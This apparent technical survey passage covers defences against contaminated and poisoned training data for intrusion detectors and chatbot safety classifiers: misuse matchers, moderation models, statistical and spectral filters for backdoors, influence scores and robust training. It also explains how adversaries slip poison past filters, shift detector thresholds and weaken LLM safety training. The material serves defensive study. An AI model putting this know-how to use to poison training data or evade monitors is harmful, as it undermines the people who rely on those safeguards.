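Cretu and colleagues also considered a broader kind of matcher, a "shadow" copy of the protected server with instruments that show whether a packet carries out an attack. It needs no signature for the attack, as long as the attack does something the instruments can detect. The method is slow. One framework imposed an overhead of 4,400% on a fully instrumented web server, and a lighter one imposed at least 20%. Cretu and colleagues warn that cleaning data this way would give only a lower bound on the attacks to be removed, because the instruments cover only certain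 classes of attack.

They also object that removing misuse, even with a matcher that finds every attack, leaves in harmless oddities that carry no information about normal behaviour, such as the random characters in web cookies. If Anagram learns thousands of random strings as normal, an attacker has more byte sequences to hide among. Voting removes many of these oddities.

Whether this is a drawback of misuse removal depends on the data. Losing random cookie strings does no harm, but the leniency of misuse removal also keeps rare legitimate requests that voting would drop.

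### Moving misuse out of the safe pool

Attacks serve no purpose in an anomaly detector's training data, so the defender can delete them. A safety classifier is trained on attacks as its unsafe examples, so when a matcher finds a jailbreak labelled safe, the defender can correct the label and move the record to the unsafe pool.

Suppose a developer has a million conversations labelled safe, of which 1,000 are actually jailbreaks. A matcher that misses 20% of them finds 800 and leaves 200. If the developer deletes the 800, the remaining 200 may be the only examples of that jailbreak in the training data, all labelled safe. If the developer instead moves the 800 to the unsafe class, the classifier sees four correctly labelled examples for every mislabelled one. It will probably learn to flag them all if the 200 resemble the 800. If the matcher missed the 200 because they use a different disguise,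 moving the others may not help.

False alarms do more harm when flagged records are moved to the unsafe pool than when they are deleted, though. Suppose the same matcher also flags 0.5% of the 999,000 harmless conversations, or 4,995, along with the 800 jailbreaks. About 86% of the flagged records are then harmless. Deleting them would still leave more than 99% of the harmless conversations for training. Moving them would put about six harmless conversations into the unsafe pool for every real jailbreak, and the classifier would learn to refuse ordinary requests.

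A developer can avoid this by removing matched records from the safe pool but adding them to the unsafe pool only after a second check. In this example, people would have to review 5,795 conversations instead of a million.

### Moderation models as the matcher

Few jailbreaks have a fixed string of bytes to search for. Developers therefore use moderation models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, which are safety classifiers that detect harmful text. A moderation model can recognise a harmful request in new wording, which a signature usually cannot. But it doesn't give the defender a readable rule that explains each deletion, and the defender has to choose a threshold for deleting text.

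Developers already use moderation models to clean chatbot training data. According to *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), many publicly documented training pipelines combine content moderation with quality selection, which keeps the records that score highest for qualities such as good writing.

Quality selection is a poor substitute for a matcher designed to detect misuse. Li and colleagues applied several quality selectors to data that contained openly harmful records. Stricter selection generally removed more of these records, because harmful text often scored low. But the results varied between selectors and datasets, and some harmful records remained even after severe cuts. In one test the selector dropped harmless records faster than harmful ones, so the harmful share of the remaining data rose.

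Content moderation rightly checks for harm, but it depends on that harm being visible in the text. Li and colleagues note that moderation models have more trouble with records that look benign but weaken a chatbot's safety training than with openly harmful ones. The problem is slightly different for a safety classifier's data, because a disguised jailbreak does contain a harmful request. But the disguise still leads to wrong labels, as the human annotators in *Paved with True Intents* found.

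### Blind spots that pass from matcher to monitor

Operators often run an anomaly detector alongside a misuse detector to catch attacks that the misuse detector's signatures miss. Cleaning the anomaly detector's training data with the same signatures partly defeats this purpose, because the attacks left in the data are those without a matching signature. The anomaly detector learns to accept these attacks, so neither system raises an alarm. The cleaning mainly restores the ability to detect attacks that the signatures would have caught anyway.

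The cleaning still has some value for such an operator, because once the known attacks are gone from the training data, the anomaly detector may flag a later variant that no longer matches the signature. The detector can also flag a new attack that never appeared in the training data, but it could do that before the cleaning too.

A safety classifier learns the moderation model's errors in the same way, and the developer may not notice if the same model both cleaned the training data and labelled the test data. Suppose a test set contains 100 jailbreaks, and the moderation model labels 80 of them unsafe and 20 safe. A classifier that catches exactly those 80 appears to miss none, although it misses 20%. A better classifier that also catches ten of the other 20 appears to raise ten false alarms, so a developer comparing these figures would pick the worse classifier. Labels from a different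 source, such as human reviewers who do not see the moderation model's verdict, would reveal the difference.

A second matcher helps to the extent that it catches attacks the first one misses. If two matchers each miss 20% of attacks and their misses are independent, only 4% of attacks escape both. Two moderation models trained on similar examples will probably miss many of the same attacks, so the share that escapes both is likely to be higher.

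Burbeck and Nadjm-Tehrani suggest voting as a possible complement to signatures. Even when signatures match only some copies of an attack, they can clear it from enough slices for the vote to remove the rest. With 100 micro-models, equal weights and a voting threshold of 0.35, an attack that 70 micro-models have learnt as normal scores 0.30 and stays. If signatures first clear the attack from the slices used to train ten of those 70, only 60 learn it, so the score rises to 0.40 and the vote removes the remaining copies.

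An adaptive adversary can exploit a matcher's blind spots. Many signatures and some moderation models are public, so the adversary may know in advance which records will pass. Li and colleagues showed that attackers can craft poisoned records that survive quality selection and still weaken a chatbot's safety training. A miss rate measured on ordinary attacks may therefore greatly understate how much deliberate poison a matcher would miss.

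## Filtering records that look statistically suspicious

The defender gives every training record a score calculated from the data themselves, then drops or relabels the records with extreme scores. Unlike misuse removal, this filtering needs no list of known attacks, because an attack that nobody has described may still lie far from the other records or be hard for the model to fit. Voting is also a filter of this kind, with the share of micro-models that flag a record as its score, but most of the tests below need only one trained model.

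Filtering also leaves operators free to choose their monitor, because a cleaned dataset can train any detector. Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* that operators must redesign a defence built into one detector's training when they switch to another.

### Distance from the centre of a class

The simplest tests measure how far a record lies from the average of its class. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied two of them, the sphere filter and the slab filter. Let x be the record as a list of numbers, c the centre of the class that its label names, and d the centre of the other class. The sphere filter keeps the record if

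‖x − c‖ ≤ r,

so it drops anything further than r from the centre in any direction. The slab filter keeps the record if

|(x − c) · (c − d)| ≤ s,

which measures distance only along the line that joins the two centres.

Suppose the safe class has its centre at (0, 0) and the unsafe class at (10, 0), with r = 9 and s = 50. A record at (8, 0) labelled safe is 8 from the safe centre, so it passes the sphere filter, but the slab filter gives it a score of 80 and drops it. A jailbreak mislabelled as safe might look like this, since the record is much closer to the unsafe centre than to the safe one. A record at (0, 12), also labelled safe, passes the slab filter with a score of 0, but the sphere filter drops it. An anomaly detector's training data usually has only one class, so only the sphere filter applies.

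Both filters need the true centres, which the defender does not know. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore tested them both with centres from clean data and with centres calculated from the poisoned data. They trained a linear classifier on each of two image datasets, handwritten 1s and 7s, and dogs and fish. With the true centres, no attack they tried pushed the error above 4%, even when the poisoned records amounted to 30% of the clean ones. With centres from the poisoned data, the same level of poisoning raised the error from about 1% on each dataset to 40% on the digits and 22% on the dogs and fish. The poison had moved the filter's centres, just as extreme values move the mean in a simple threshold. The filter still protected both datasets up to about 5% poison.

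Text was much harder to protect. On a set of 25,000 reviews, 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%, even though the filter used the true class centres. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the 89,527 word features, most of them irrelevant, which leave a lot of room for poison within the filter's limits without moving the two classes further apart. Safety classifiers also work on text, but they usually use features learnt by a language model, which may separate the classes better than word counts do.

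### A bound on the damage

Testing a filter against known attacks cannot rule out a better attack. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore calculated an approximate upper limit on the harm from any attack that adds records, even if the attacker knows the filter and all the clean data.

Take any fixed model θ, and let ε be the number of poisoned records divided by the number of clean ones. Define

U(θ) = (average loss of θ on the clean data) + ε × (largest loss of θ on any record the filter would keep).

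Loss measures how badly a model fits a record. For a fixed model θ, the adversary raises the total loss on the clean and poisoned records most by placing every poisoned record at the point, among those the filter keeps, where the loss is largest. U(θ) is the resulting total. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so the trained model's total cannot exceed U(θ) for any θ. Losses are never negative, so its loss on the clean records alone cannot exceed U(θ) either. The defender calculates U for many models and takes the lowest value as the bound.

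Suppose a model has an average clean loss of 0.05, and its largest loss on any record inside the filter is 2. With 3% poison, the bound is 0.05 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.11. Steinhardt and colleagues used a loss that is at least 1 for every misclassified record, so the classifier would get at most about 11% of cases wrong. If the filter also let through records with a loss of 10, the bound would rise to 0.35. A filter therefore helps to the extent that it limits a good model's largest loss on the records it lets through.

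With 30% poison and true centres, the method certified that the error would be at most 7% on the digits and 10% on the dogs and fish. On those images, the loss under the worst attack found was close to the certified bound, so the bound was not overly cautious. On the text data, the loss under the worst attack found was far below the bound.

The bound rests on several assumptions about the filter and the training:

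- The poison cannot change which records the filter keeps. For filters that learn their centres from the data, Steinhardt and colleagues could only estimate a bound, without the same guarantee.
- The filter removes no clean records that matter to the model. They mention thresholds that remove 30% of the data as an example, and few monitors could lose that much without harm.
- The loss on the training data is close to the loss on new data.
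- The loss is convex, meaning that training cannot get stuck at a poor solution. This excludes neural networks, and with them most current monitors.

The calculation also needs the clean data, so defenders can use it to compare filters on known datasets before choosing one to use. It bounds the average loss, whereas the certificates from voting cover individual predictions. If one kind of jailbreak makes up 1% of the test data, a classifier that misses all of it loses only one percentage point of accuracy, which is well within a bound of 7%.

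### Neighbours and training loss

Normal behaviour often has no single centre. A server may handle short requests by day and large backups by night, and the average of the two resembles neither. A nearest-neighbour test scores a record by its distance to the few records closest to it, or by how many of them carry a different label. It accepts both the requests and the backups, since each has plenty of similar records nearby. But it can also accept an attack that appears many times, because the copies are close to one another.

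Another test trains a model on all the data and drops the records with the highest loss. The model tends to fit most records well because they are harmless and agree with one another, but a jailbreak labelled safe tends to have a high loss because it contradicts the correctly labelled jailbreaks. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* leaves open whether the Steinhardt bound can be extended to this test.

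Poison can distort these tests, just as it can distort the centres. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) calls outlier removal brittle because neighbours, losses and similar signals all depend on the training data or on the model trained on it. Two records that are similar by the filter's measures can also affect the model in quite different ways during training.

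### Changes early in training

The loss test can also fail with a large neural network, because the network can eventually memorise the attacks, and their loss may then be as low as that of normal records by the end of training. Masakuna and colleagues look at the start of training instead. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each record and then tries to reconstruct it, for only ten passes through the data.

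After each pass t, they calculate the cosine similarity s(t) between a record and its reconstruction, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. The record's score is the standard deviation of the changes from one pass to the next:

σ = standard deviation of s(t) − s(t − 1) over the ten passes.

Suppose one record's similarity rises by 0.05 at every pass, while another's alternately rises by 0.2 and falls by 0.1. If both start at 0.4, both end at 0.9, so a test based only on the final reconstruction could not distinguish them. But the first record's score is 0 and the second's is 0.15. Masakuna and colleagues expect attacks to behave more like the second record, because the unfinished network reconstructs them erratically.

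An isolation forest, a standard anomaly detector, then identifies the unusual scores. It splits the data at random and flags values that only a few splits separate from the rest. Many other methods require the operator to state what share of the data is contaminated, which few operators know. The isolation forest instead estimates a cutoff from the scores.

Masakuna and colleagues tested the method on ten datasets, including network traffic, card payments, heart recordings and images, and added real anomalies to the training data at nine levels of contamination. The filter kept at least 90% of the normal records and in some cases removed all the contamination. Across eight detectors, F1 improved by 11.2% on average and accuracy by 7.3%.

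The benefit depended heavily on the detector. Averaged over the ten datasets, the F1 score rose from 0.23 to 0.50 for local outlier factor, but only from 0.72 to 0.74 for an autoencoder. This fits the results of Ozbek and colleagues, who found that a little contamination greatly worsened local outlier factor's performance. The averages are safer to rely on than any single result, because two tables in the paper assign some of the same gains to different datasets.

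The filter had trouble once contamination exceeded about 23%, probably because the attacks were no longer rare enough to have unusual scores. It also removed records from data that contained no anomalies. The researchers sampled the added records from ordinary anomalies, so the results don't show how well the filter handles poison chosen to pass it.

### Spectral signatures

A backdoor gives its poisoned records something in common, and this can show up as a direction in the features that a network learns. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, built a filter on this idea:

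1. Train a network on all the data, poison included.
2. For each class, take the features R(x) that one of the network's later layers produces for every record, and subtract their mean, R̄.
3. Find the direction v along which these centred features vary most. This is the leading direction of their covariance.
4. Score each record by its squared distance from the mean along that direction: score(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
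5. Drop the records with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest.

The defender must supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned records, and the filter drops 1.5 times that number from every class.

The method needs a trained network because, as Tran and colleagues found, the signal is too weak to detect in the raw images, where harmless variation hides it. A network that has learnt the backdoor amplifies the trigger feature, since that feature alone is enough to predict the label. In one class, adding poison raised the leading singular value, which measures the spread along v, from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second rose only from 892 to 1,031.

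Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the filter separates the two groups. If poisoned records make up a share ε of the class, and neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, it is enough that

(distance between the two groups' means)² ≥ 6σ² / ε.

The proof requires the means to lie about 11σ apart at 5% poison and about 24σ apart at 1%, because a smaller group has less effect on the leading direction. Tran and colleagues did not try to find the smallest possible constant, so the filter may work at shorter distances, but the proof covers fewer cases as the poison becomes rarer. Yet in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), every attack tested on models of program code succeeded completely, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

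In the main experiment, 250 poisoned images in a class of 5,000 were enough to make a network misclassify more than 90% of test images that contained the trigger. Its accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 92% to 93%, the same as without poison. After filtering and retraining, the network's error rate on images with the trigger was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

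The filter also removed many harmless images. With a limit of 250, it drops 375 images from each of the ten classes. Even if it catches all the poison, it also drops 125 harmless images from the poisoned class and 375 from each of the other nine, for a total of 3,500, or 7% of the 50,000 clean images.

Later work changed the score. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) found that one direction was not always enough for program code, and measured each record's distance from the mean along the ten leading directions together. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) leaves out the squaring and flags only records well above the mean. Because the sign of v is arbitrary, a defender who uses that version must also work out which end holds the poisoned records.

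Spectral filtering is better at detecting backdoors than accidental contamination. A hundred unrelated jailbreaks mislabelled as safe may share no feature, in which case no single direction would reveal them. A harmless minority of records that share a feature, such as conversations in an uncommon language, could produce the leading direction instead.

### The effect of a record on the model

The tests so far check whether a record is unusual, but an unusual record may do no harm. Rejection on negative impact, which Nelson and colleagues introduced in 2008, measures harm directly. The defender trains the monitor once with the record and once without it, compares the two versions on a set of test records, and rejects the record if including it makes the monitor noticeably worse.

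This takes a lot of computation. If one training run takes a minute, testing 10,000 records one by one takes almost seven days. The test can also miss repeated attacks. When the data contain 100 near-identical copies of an attack, leaving out one copy changes almost nothing, since the monitor still learns the same thing from the other 99. Adding each record to a small trusted set avoids this problem, because the first copy makes a difference there.

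The test records must also be trusted, or the defender may keep whatever agrees with the poison. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) notes that trusted data can be expensive or impossible to collect, and that a defender with plenty of it could train on it alone.

Influence functions estimate the effect of a record without retraining. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *IMPACT*, used them to clean time series, such as server measurements and heart recordings. For a training record z and validation records t, the score is

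influence(z) = − Σ ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z), summed over all t.

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on record z with respect to the model's parameters. Multiplying it by H⁻¹, the inverse of a matrix that describes the curvature of the training loss, estimates how far the parameters would move if z were given more weight. ∇L(t) is then used to estimate how that movement would change the loss on validation record t. A positive total means that giving z more weight would make the model worse on the validation set.

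Zhou and colleagues treat every supposedly normal record with a positive score as a hidden anomaly and relabel it. For a simplified version of their loss, they show that relabelling a record changes the validation loss by about −2 × influence / N, where N is the number of training records. Dropping the record changes the loss by half as much, so in theory relabelling should help twice as much.

They tested this on eight datasets with 2% contamination and ten labelled anomalies of each kind. The averages below come from their results for the full method and three variants.

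| Treatment of suspects | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Left in the data as normal | 68.0% |
| Dropped | 71.0% |
| Relabelled as anomalies | 71.9% |
| Randomly chosen records relabelled instead | 65.4% |

Most of the gain came from removing the suspicious records from the normal class. Relabelling them added less than one percentage point on average, and on each dataset this gain was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. In a harder test on four of the datasets, where all the labelled anomalies came from one class, relabelling added about two points on average. In that test, the relabelled records could supply examples of anomaly types that nobody had labelled. Random relabelling did worse than no cleaning.

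The method still worked well as contamination rose from 2% to 10%. But Zhou and colleagues drew the validation set at random from the training data, so it probably contained some of the same contamination, and a larger amount could distort the scores. A cut-off at zero is also strict, because the influences of all training records in a fully trained model add up to zero, so some harmless records will usually score above zero even if the data are clean.

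### The cost to rare legitimate behaviour

Suppose a defender filters 10,000 records, of which 1% are attacks. The filter catches 95% of the attacks (its recall) but also drops 5% of the harmless records (its false positive rate).

| | Attacks | Harmless records |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 100 | 9,900 |
| Dropped | 95 | 495 |
| Kept | 5 | 9,405 |

The share of attacks falls from 1% to about 0.05%. But the filter drops about five harmless records for every attack.

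Filters do not drop harmless records at random. Masakuna and colleagues found that most of the normal records their filter wrongly removed lay in or at the edges of sparse regions of the data. Losing 495 harmless records at random would hardly matter, since 9,405 similar ones would remain. But suppose 200 of the harmless records come from a backup that runs once a month. If the filter drops all 200, the detector will raise an alarm every month, just as it would if a vote had removed them. In the worst case, the 495 dropped records cover whole kinds of behaviour that make up 5% of ordinary traffic, and the detector flags all of it, giving a false alarm rate of 5%.

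Filtering can harm a safety classifier in a similar way. Suppose the training data include 300 safe and 20 unsafe conversations in Welsh, and a filter applied to the safe data removes 250 of the Welsh conversations because they differ from the English majority. The ratio of safe to unsafe Welsh conversations falls from 15:1 to 2.5:1, and the classifier may learn to treat Welsh itself as a sign of unsafe content.

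A looser filter reduces these losses. If it caught 80% of the attacks and dropped 1% of the harmless records, it would remove 80 attacks and 99 harmless records, leaving 20 attacks. That may be a good trade-off for a detector like ADAM, which learns only frequent patterns, but for ADWICE even five leftover attacks may be too many.

As with misuse removal, people can check the flagged records (590 in the first example) and return the records of the monthly backup to the training data. They may also return a poisoned record if the adversary has made it look harmless enough.

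## Training methods that tolerate bad records

A filter decides which records to remove before ordinary training, and wrongly keeping or removing a record can harm the monitor. A tolerant training method keeps all the records but limits how much any one of them can change the result. *Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks* presents these as the two natural defences if poisoned records are treated as outliers.

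Tolerant training does not delete rare legitimate records, although it often reduces their influence along with that of the bad records. The defender also has no list of deletions to check, because the bad records are still in the data.

### Medians and the breakdown point

In the request-counting server example, 100 attack records raised the threshold from 130 to about 165, so the attack at 160 passed. A more tolerant detector uses the median instead of the mean, and the median absolute deviation instead of the standard deviation. The median absolute deviation is the median of the records' distances from their median. The defender multiplies it by 1.4826 so that it equals the standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve.

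On the clean data, the threshold is still 130. Including the 100 attack records raises the median to about 101.3 and the scaled deviation to about 11.3. The threshold becomes 101.3 + 3 × 11.3, or about 135, so the detector still flags the attack at 160.

The median resists extreme values because it depends only on the order of the records. A single record with the value 1,000 raised the old threshold to about 191, but it leaves the new threshold at about 130 because it has no more effect than a record with the value 110 would.

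An estimate's resistance to bad records is measured by its breakdown point, the smallest share of bad records that lets an adversary move the estimate as far as they like. A single bad record can do this to the mean, so the mean's breakdown point is effectively zero. The median and the median absolute deviation have a breakdown point of 50%, the highest possible for estimates of this kind.

A detector can still fail well before its breakdown point. About 420 copies of the attack, or 30% of the data, would raise the tolerant threshold to 160 and let the attack through, compared with 82 copies for the original threshold. Attacks close to normal behaviour require even fewer poisoned records. A value of 133 sets off the alarm when the detector is trained on clean data, but passes once poisoning raises the threshold to 135.

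On clean data that follow a bell curve, the median also needs about 57% more records than the mean to be equally precise. This matters little for a detector trained on thousands of records from a server, but more for one that learns a single user's habits from a few weeks of activity.

### Robust components for network traffic

Most detectors track many measurements at once. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) applied the same idea to a detector for backbone networks, which carry traffic between cities. The detector measures the traffic volume on every link. These volumes tend to rise and fall together, partly because the same traffic crosses several links, so a few patterns account for most of the variation.

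Principal component analysis (PCA) finds these patterns as the directions of greatest variance, much as the spectral filter for backdoors does. The detector treats the first few directions as normal and measures what they leave unexplained:

score(y) = ‖y − PPᵀy‖²,

where y lists the link volumes at one moment, measured from their averages, and the columns of P are the normal directions. A score above the threshold raises an alarm.

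Bad records can mislead PCA because variance squares each record's distance from the mean. Suppose 1,000 ordinary records have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along a second, perpendicular direction. PCA treats the first direction as normal, so an attack 30 units out along the second stands out. Now add 20 records that lie 80 units out along the second direction, ten on each side. The variance along the second direction rises from 1 to about 126, while the variance along the first is about 98. If the detector keeps one component, PCA now picks the second direction, and the detector misses the attack because that component fully accounts for it.

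Ozbek and colleagues found PCA fairly stable when its training data included ordinary attack records. Rubinstein and colleagues studied a deliberate adversary, who can add traffic to turn PCA's components towards a planned attack. The same group had found in earlier work that keeping more components did not help.

The ANTIDOTE defence changes two parts of the detector. First, it looks for the directions with the greatest median absolute deviation rather than variance. In the example, the scaled deviation is about 9.8 along the original direction and 1.02 across it, so the extra records do not change the component's direction.

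The second change is to the threshold, which bad records can inflate even when the components are right, as they did for the server. ANTIDOTE therefore estimates the typical score and its spread with the median and the median absolute deviation. It also replaces the bell curve behind the original threshold with a Laplace distribution, which allows for more extreme values in normal traffic.

The robust detector resisted the poisoning and had a much lower false alarm rate under attack than ordinary PCA. But the adversary in these tests chose the poison to mislead ordinary PCA, so one that targeted the robust detector might do better.

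### How far an adversary can move a centre

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated the most that an adversary could achieve against a simple detector that keeps learning while it runs. The detector flags any record more than a fixed radius r from the centre of the training data. It treats all other records as normal and uses them to update the centre. The adversary knows the algorithm and the training data, and can add records but not change existing ones.

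The radius limits the influence of each record, because the detector ignores anything beyond it. If the detector has learnt from n clean records and keeps everything it accepts, the first added record can move the centre by about r/n, and later ones by less, as the total grows. After i added records, the centre has moved by at most

ln(1 + i/n) radii.

If the training set has 1,000 clean records, the adversary must add at least 1,718 records of its own to move the centre by one radius, and at least 19,086 to move it by three.

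However, a detector that keeps every record adapts more and more slowly to legitimate changes. Operators usually prefer a fixed-size window, in which new records replace old ones. The influence of each added record then stays at r/n, and i added records can move the centre by i/n radii. Moving it three radii now takes only 3,000 records. Kloft and Laskov also tried removing the old record most similar to the new one, hoping to keep the window diverse. In simulations the centre still moved in proportion to the number of added records, and it moved faster when the data had more features.

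Both results assume that the adversary supplies every new record. In practice, normal records keep arriving and pull the centre back. Let ν be the adversary's share of new records, and D the distance the centre has moved, in radii. Each adversarial record adds at most 1/n to D. Each normal record subtracts D/n on average, because normal records still cluster around the original centre. The expected change per record is therefore at most

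[ν − (1 − ν)D] / n.

On average, an adversary who controls a fraction ν of the records cannot push the centre further than D = ν / (1 − ν) radii, however long the attack lasts. This limit is about 0.05 radii for an adversary with 5% of the records, 0.11 with 10%, 0.25 with 20% and 1 with half.

An attack 1.2 radii from the original centre passes once the centre has moved 0.2 radii towards it, which requires poisoning about 17% of the records. For an attack at two radii, the figure is half. The defence therefore works best against attacks that look very different from normal behaviour.

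A larger window slows the adversary but does not reduce the maximum shift in the centre. With a window of 1,000 records and an adversary who supplies 10% of records, the centre can reach half its maximum shift after about 770 new records, which may take only seconds on a busy network.

The ceiling depends on three further assumptions:

- The detector starts from clean data.
- The radius stays fixed. Kloft and Laskov expect staff to set it by hand after looking at false alarms, and warn that a detector that learns its own radius gives the adversary another target.
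- The detector accepts every normal record, however far the centre has moved.

The last assumption is unrealistic, because some normal records fall outside the radius when the centre moves. The detector then rejects those records, which would have pulled the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a second limit, under which the operator stops the updates when the false alarm rate rises too high. They report that tests on real web traffic confirmed their bounds.

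### Doubtful labels and smaller weights

A neural network has no single centre to protect. Recent methods instead change how much each record contributes to training, or in which direction.

Latent outlier exposure, which Qiu and colleagues introduced in 2022, alternates between two steps. The network first scores all the records and marks those with the highest scores as probable anomalies. It then trains on all the records, learning to give unmarked ones low scores and marked ones high scores. In a softer version, each marked record counts as half normal and half anomalous. A harmless record marked in one round can lose its mark in the next.

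The operator has to state in advance what share of the records to mark as suspect. Patra and Ben Taieb (2025) explain in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* that without this figure, training can settle on a useless answer, such as marking nothing. If 2% of the records are anomalies but the operator states 10%, the network wrongly treats at least 8% of the data as suspect.

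Das and Bhuyan (2026), in *Multi-Cue Anomaly Detection and Localization under Data Contamination*, avoid the need to state a share. Their detector, which looks for defects in photographs, gives records with a high loss less weight. With their settings, the weight is proportional to

(0.9 × loss + 0.1)^(−1.11).

A record with a loss of 2 therefore counts about one thirteenth as much as a record with a loss of 0.1. This weighting is a gentler form of the filter that drops high-loss records. Records of unusual but harmless parts still contribute to training, but so do records of mislabelled defects.

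The detector also learns from ten labelled defects per kind of object and from artificial defects. For each new photograph, it combines three scores: how far the image differs from normal, how uncertain a classifier is about it, and how strongly another part of the network marks some area as defective.

Das and Bhuyan tested it at three levels of contamination on MVTec, a collection of 5,354 photographs of 15 kinds of industrial objects and surfaces. The figures are AUROC scores.

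| Method | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore, which assumes clean data | 80.5% | 73.5% | 68.8% |
| Latent outlier exposure | 83.8% | 82.7% | 81.6% |
| Adaptive deviation learning, an earlier method with the same weights | 92.4% | 90.8% | 87.3% |
| Das and Bhuyan's method | 95.7% | 94.7% | 92.9% |

As contamination rose from 10% to 20%, latent outlier exposure lost 2.2 percentage points, while PatchCore lost 11.7. The comparison is inexact because latent outlier exposure used a larger network and added contamination differently.

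Much of the new method's lead over its predecessor probably comes from the labelled defects. In a separate comparison at 10% contamination, the method reached 94.1% with its first score alone and 95.5% with all three. A factory can easily collect ten examples, but a network operator may not have ten of each kind of intrusion.

These tests simulated only accidental contamination. Das and Bhuyan took defective images from the test set, added heavy noise and labelled them normal. The weighting relies on bad records being hard to fit, and an adversary could choose bad records that are easy to fit.

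### Correcting the scores afterwards

Some operators buy a finished detector and can neither retrain it nor see its training data. Patra and Ben Taieb leave such a detector as it is and correct its scores with a second source of evidence:

corrected score = detector's score + evidence / β.

A higher score means a more normal record, and β controls how much the evidence counts. Suppose a contaminated detector gives a scratched part 0.8 and a sound part 0.7, so the scratched part looks more normal. If the evidence is 0.3 for the scratched part and 0.6 for the sound one, and β is 0.5, the corrected scores are 1.4 and 1.9, and the sound part correctly ranks as more normal.

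For photographs, the evidence came from CLIP, a model that compares images with text. It measured whether each image was closer to descriptions of a normal object or of a damaged one. CLIP was not trained on the contaminated data, so the bad records could not affect its scores. For tables of numbers, Patra and Ben Taieb ran standard anomaly detectors, such as local outlier factor, on the test records themselves. An attacker who sends many similar attacks at once might cause such a detector to score them as normal.

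With 10% contamination and β set to 0.5, the correction raised AUROC in 39 of 56 combinations of detector and image dataset, but the gains and losses were very uneven.

| Detector and images | Detector alone | CLIP alone | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore, MVTec | 70.5% | 86.3% | 86.5% |
| CFLOW, MVTec | 87.6% | 86.3% | 88.0% |
| ULSAD, MVTec | 91.9% | 86.3% | 91.3% |
| Reverse distillation, Real-IAD | 89.1% | 65.7% | 69.4% |

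PatchCore gained 16 points from the correction, but CLIP alone would have done almost as well. Reverse distillation lost nearly 20 points because CLIP was poor at recognising defects in the Real-IAD photographs. The correction helps most when the evidence is at least about as good as the detector, but an operator may not know whether the evidence is that good without labelled anomalies.

Patra and Ben Taieb also developed a version that sets β automatically, favoring whichever source gives more confident scores. In the last example, this raised the AUROC only slightly, to 72.8%, because confident scores can be wrong.

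This contamination was also accidental. The test on industrial photographs was unusually hard for the uncorrected detectors because the defective images that Patra and Ben Taieb added to the training data also stayed in the test set. PatchCore compares new images with stored features of its training images, so it had already stored some of the test defects as normal. This may be why it scored only 70.5%, ten points lower than in Das and Bhuyan's test on the same collection with the same share of contamination. The correction would probably improve detection less for defects that the detector had never seen.

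### Pretraining on contaminated examples

A detector can also learn in advance what contaminated data look like. In *TACTIC for Navigating the Unknown*, Marszałek, Kuśmierczyk and Śmieja (2026) trained a transformer on many artificial tables. Each table had a context, representing an operator's unlabelled training data, and further records to classify. In one version, they hid anomalies in some contexts, numbering between 5% and 30% of the normal records. They gave the network the correct labels for the records it had to classify, so it learnt to work out what was normal from a context that contained anomalies.

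The operator then supplies real records as the context, and the network classifies new ones without further training. Bad records in the context can still cause it to misclassify new ones, but they do not change the network. If the operator later finds attack records in the context, deleting them removes their influence without retraining.

Marszałek and colleagues compared this version with one trained only on clean contexts, on real datasets from areas such as medicine, finance and network security. The table gives the average AUROC, with isolation forest for comparison.

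| Anomalies in the context | Pretrained on clean contexts | Pretrained on contaminated contexts | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.4% | 87.2% | 82.3% |
| 5% | 75.6% | 80.3% | 75.8% |
| 10% | 70.8% | 74.8% | 69.1% |

Pretraining on contaminated contexts lowered performance by about three points on clean data and raised it by four to five points on contaminated data. An operator confident that the data are clean would do better with the version not pretrained on contaminated contexts. The rows use different datasets because each contamination level required datasets with enough anomalies, so the fall from one row to the next is not due to contamination alone.

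The benefit also depends on the artificial tables. Most of them came from a generator that produces classification problems, with some classes relabelled as anomalies. When Marszałek and colleagues left these tables out of pretraining, average AUROC on contaminated contexts fell from 80.6% to 64.3%. Attacks unlike anything in the artificial tables could cause a similar loss.

The anomalies in the contexts were ordinary, not records that an adversary had chosen. In a further test on artificial data, the network did worst on anomalies that form a tight group of their own, as repeated copies of one attack would.

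## How much of the training data the adversary reaches

Training methods that tolerate bad records work only while those records stay below some share of the data, and voting among models trained on separate slices requires enough slices to be free of poison. A defender who relies on either method has to guess how much of the data the adversary reaches. Published results differ on how much poison to expect and on whether to measure it as a number of records, a share of the data or a spread over time.

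### An attack in every slice

Cretu and colleagues tested the case that voting cannot handle by putting a packet from one of the forum attacks into every slice and into the traffic to be cleaned. They ran the vote with a threshold of 0.35. Every micro-model learnt the attack as normal, so the packet stayed in the training data.

| Host | Attacks detected, nothing planted | Attacks detected, attack in every slice | False alarm rate, nothing planted | False alarm rate, attack in every slice |
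|---|---|---|---|---|
| www1 | 100% | 29.29% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| www | 100% | 38.27% | 0.26% | 0.26% |
| lists | 100% | 35.80% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

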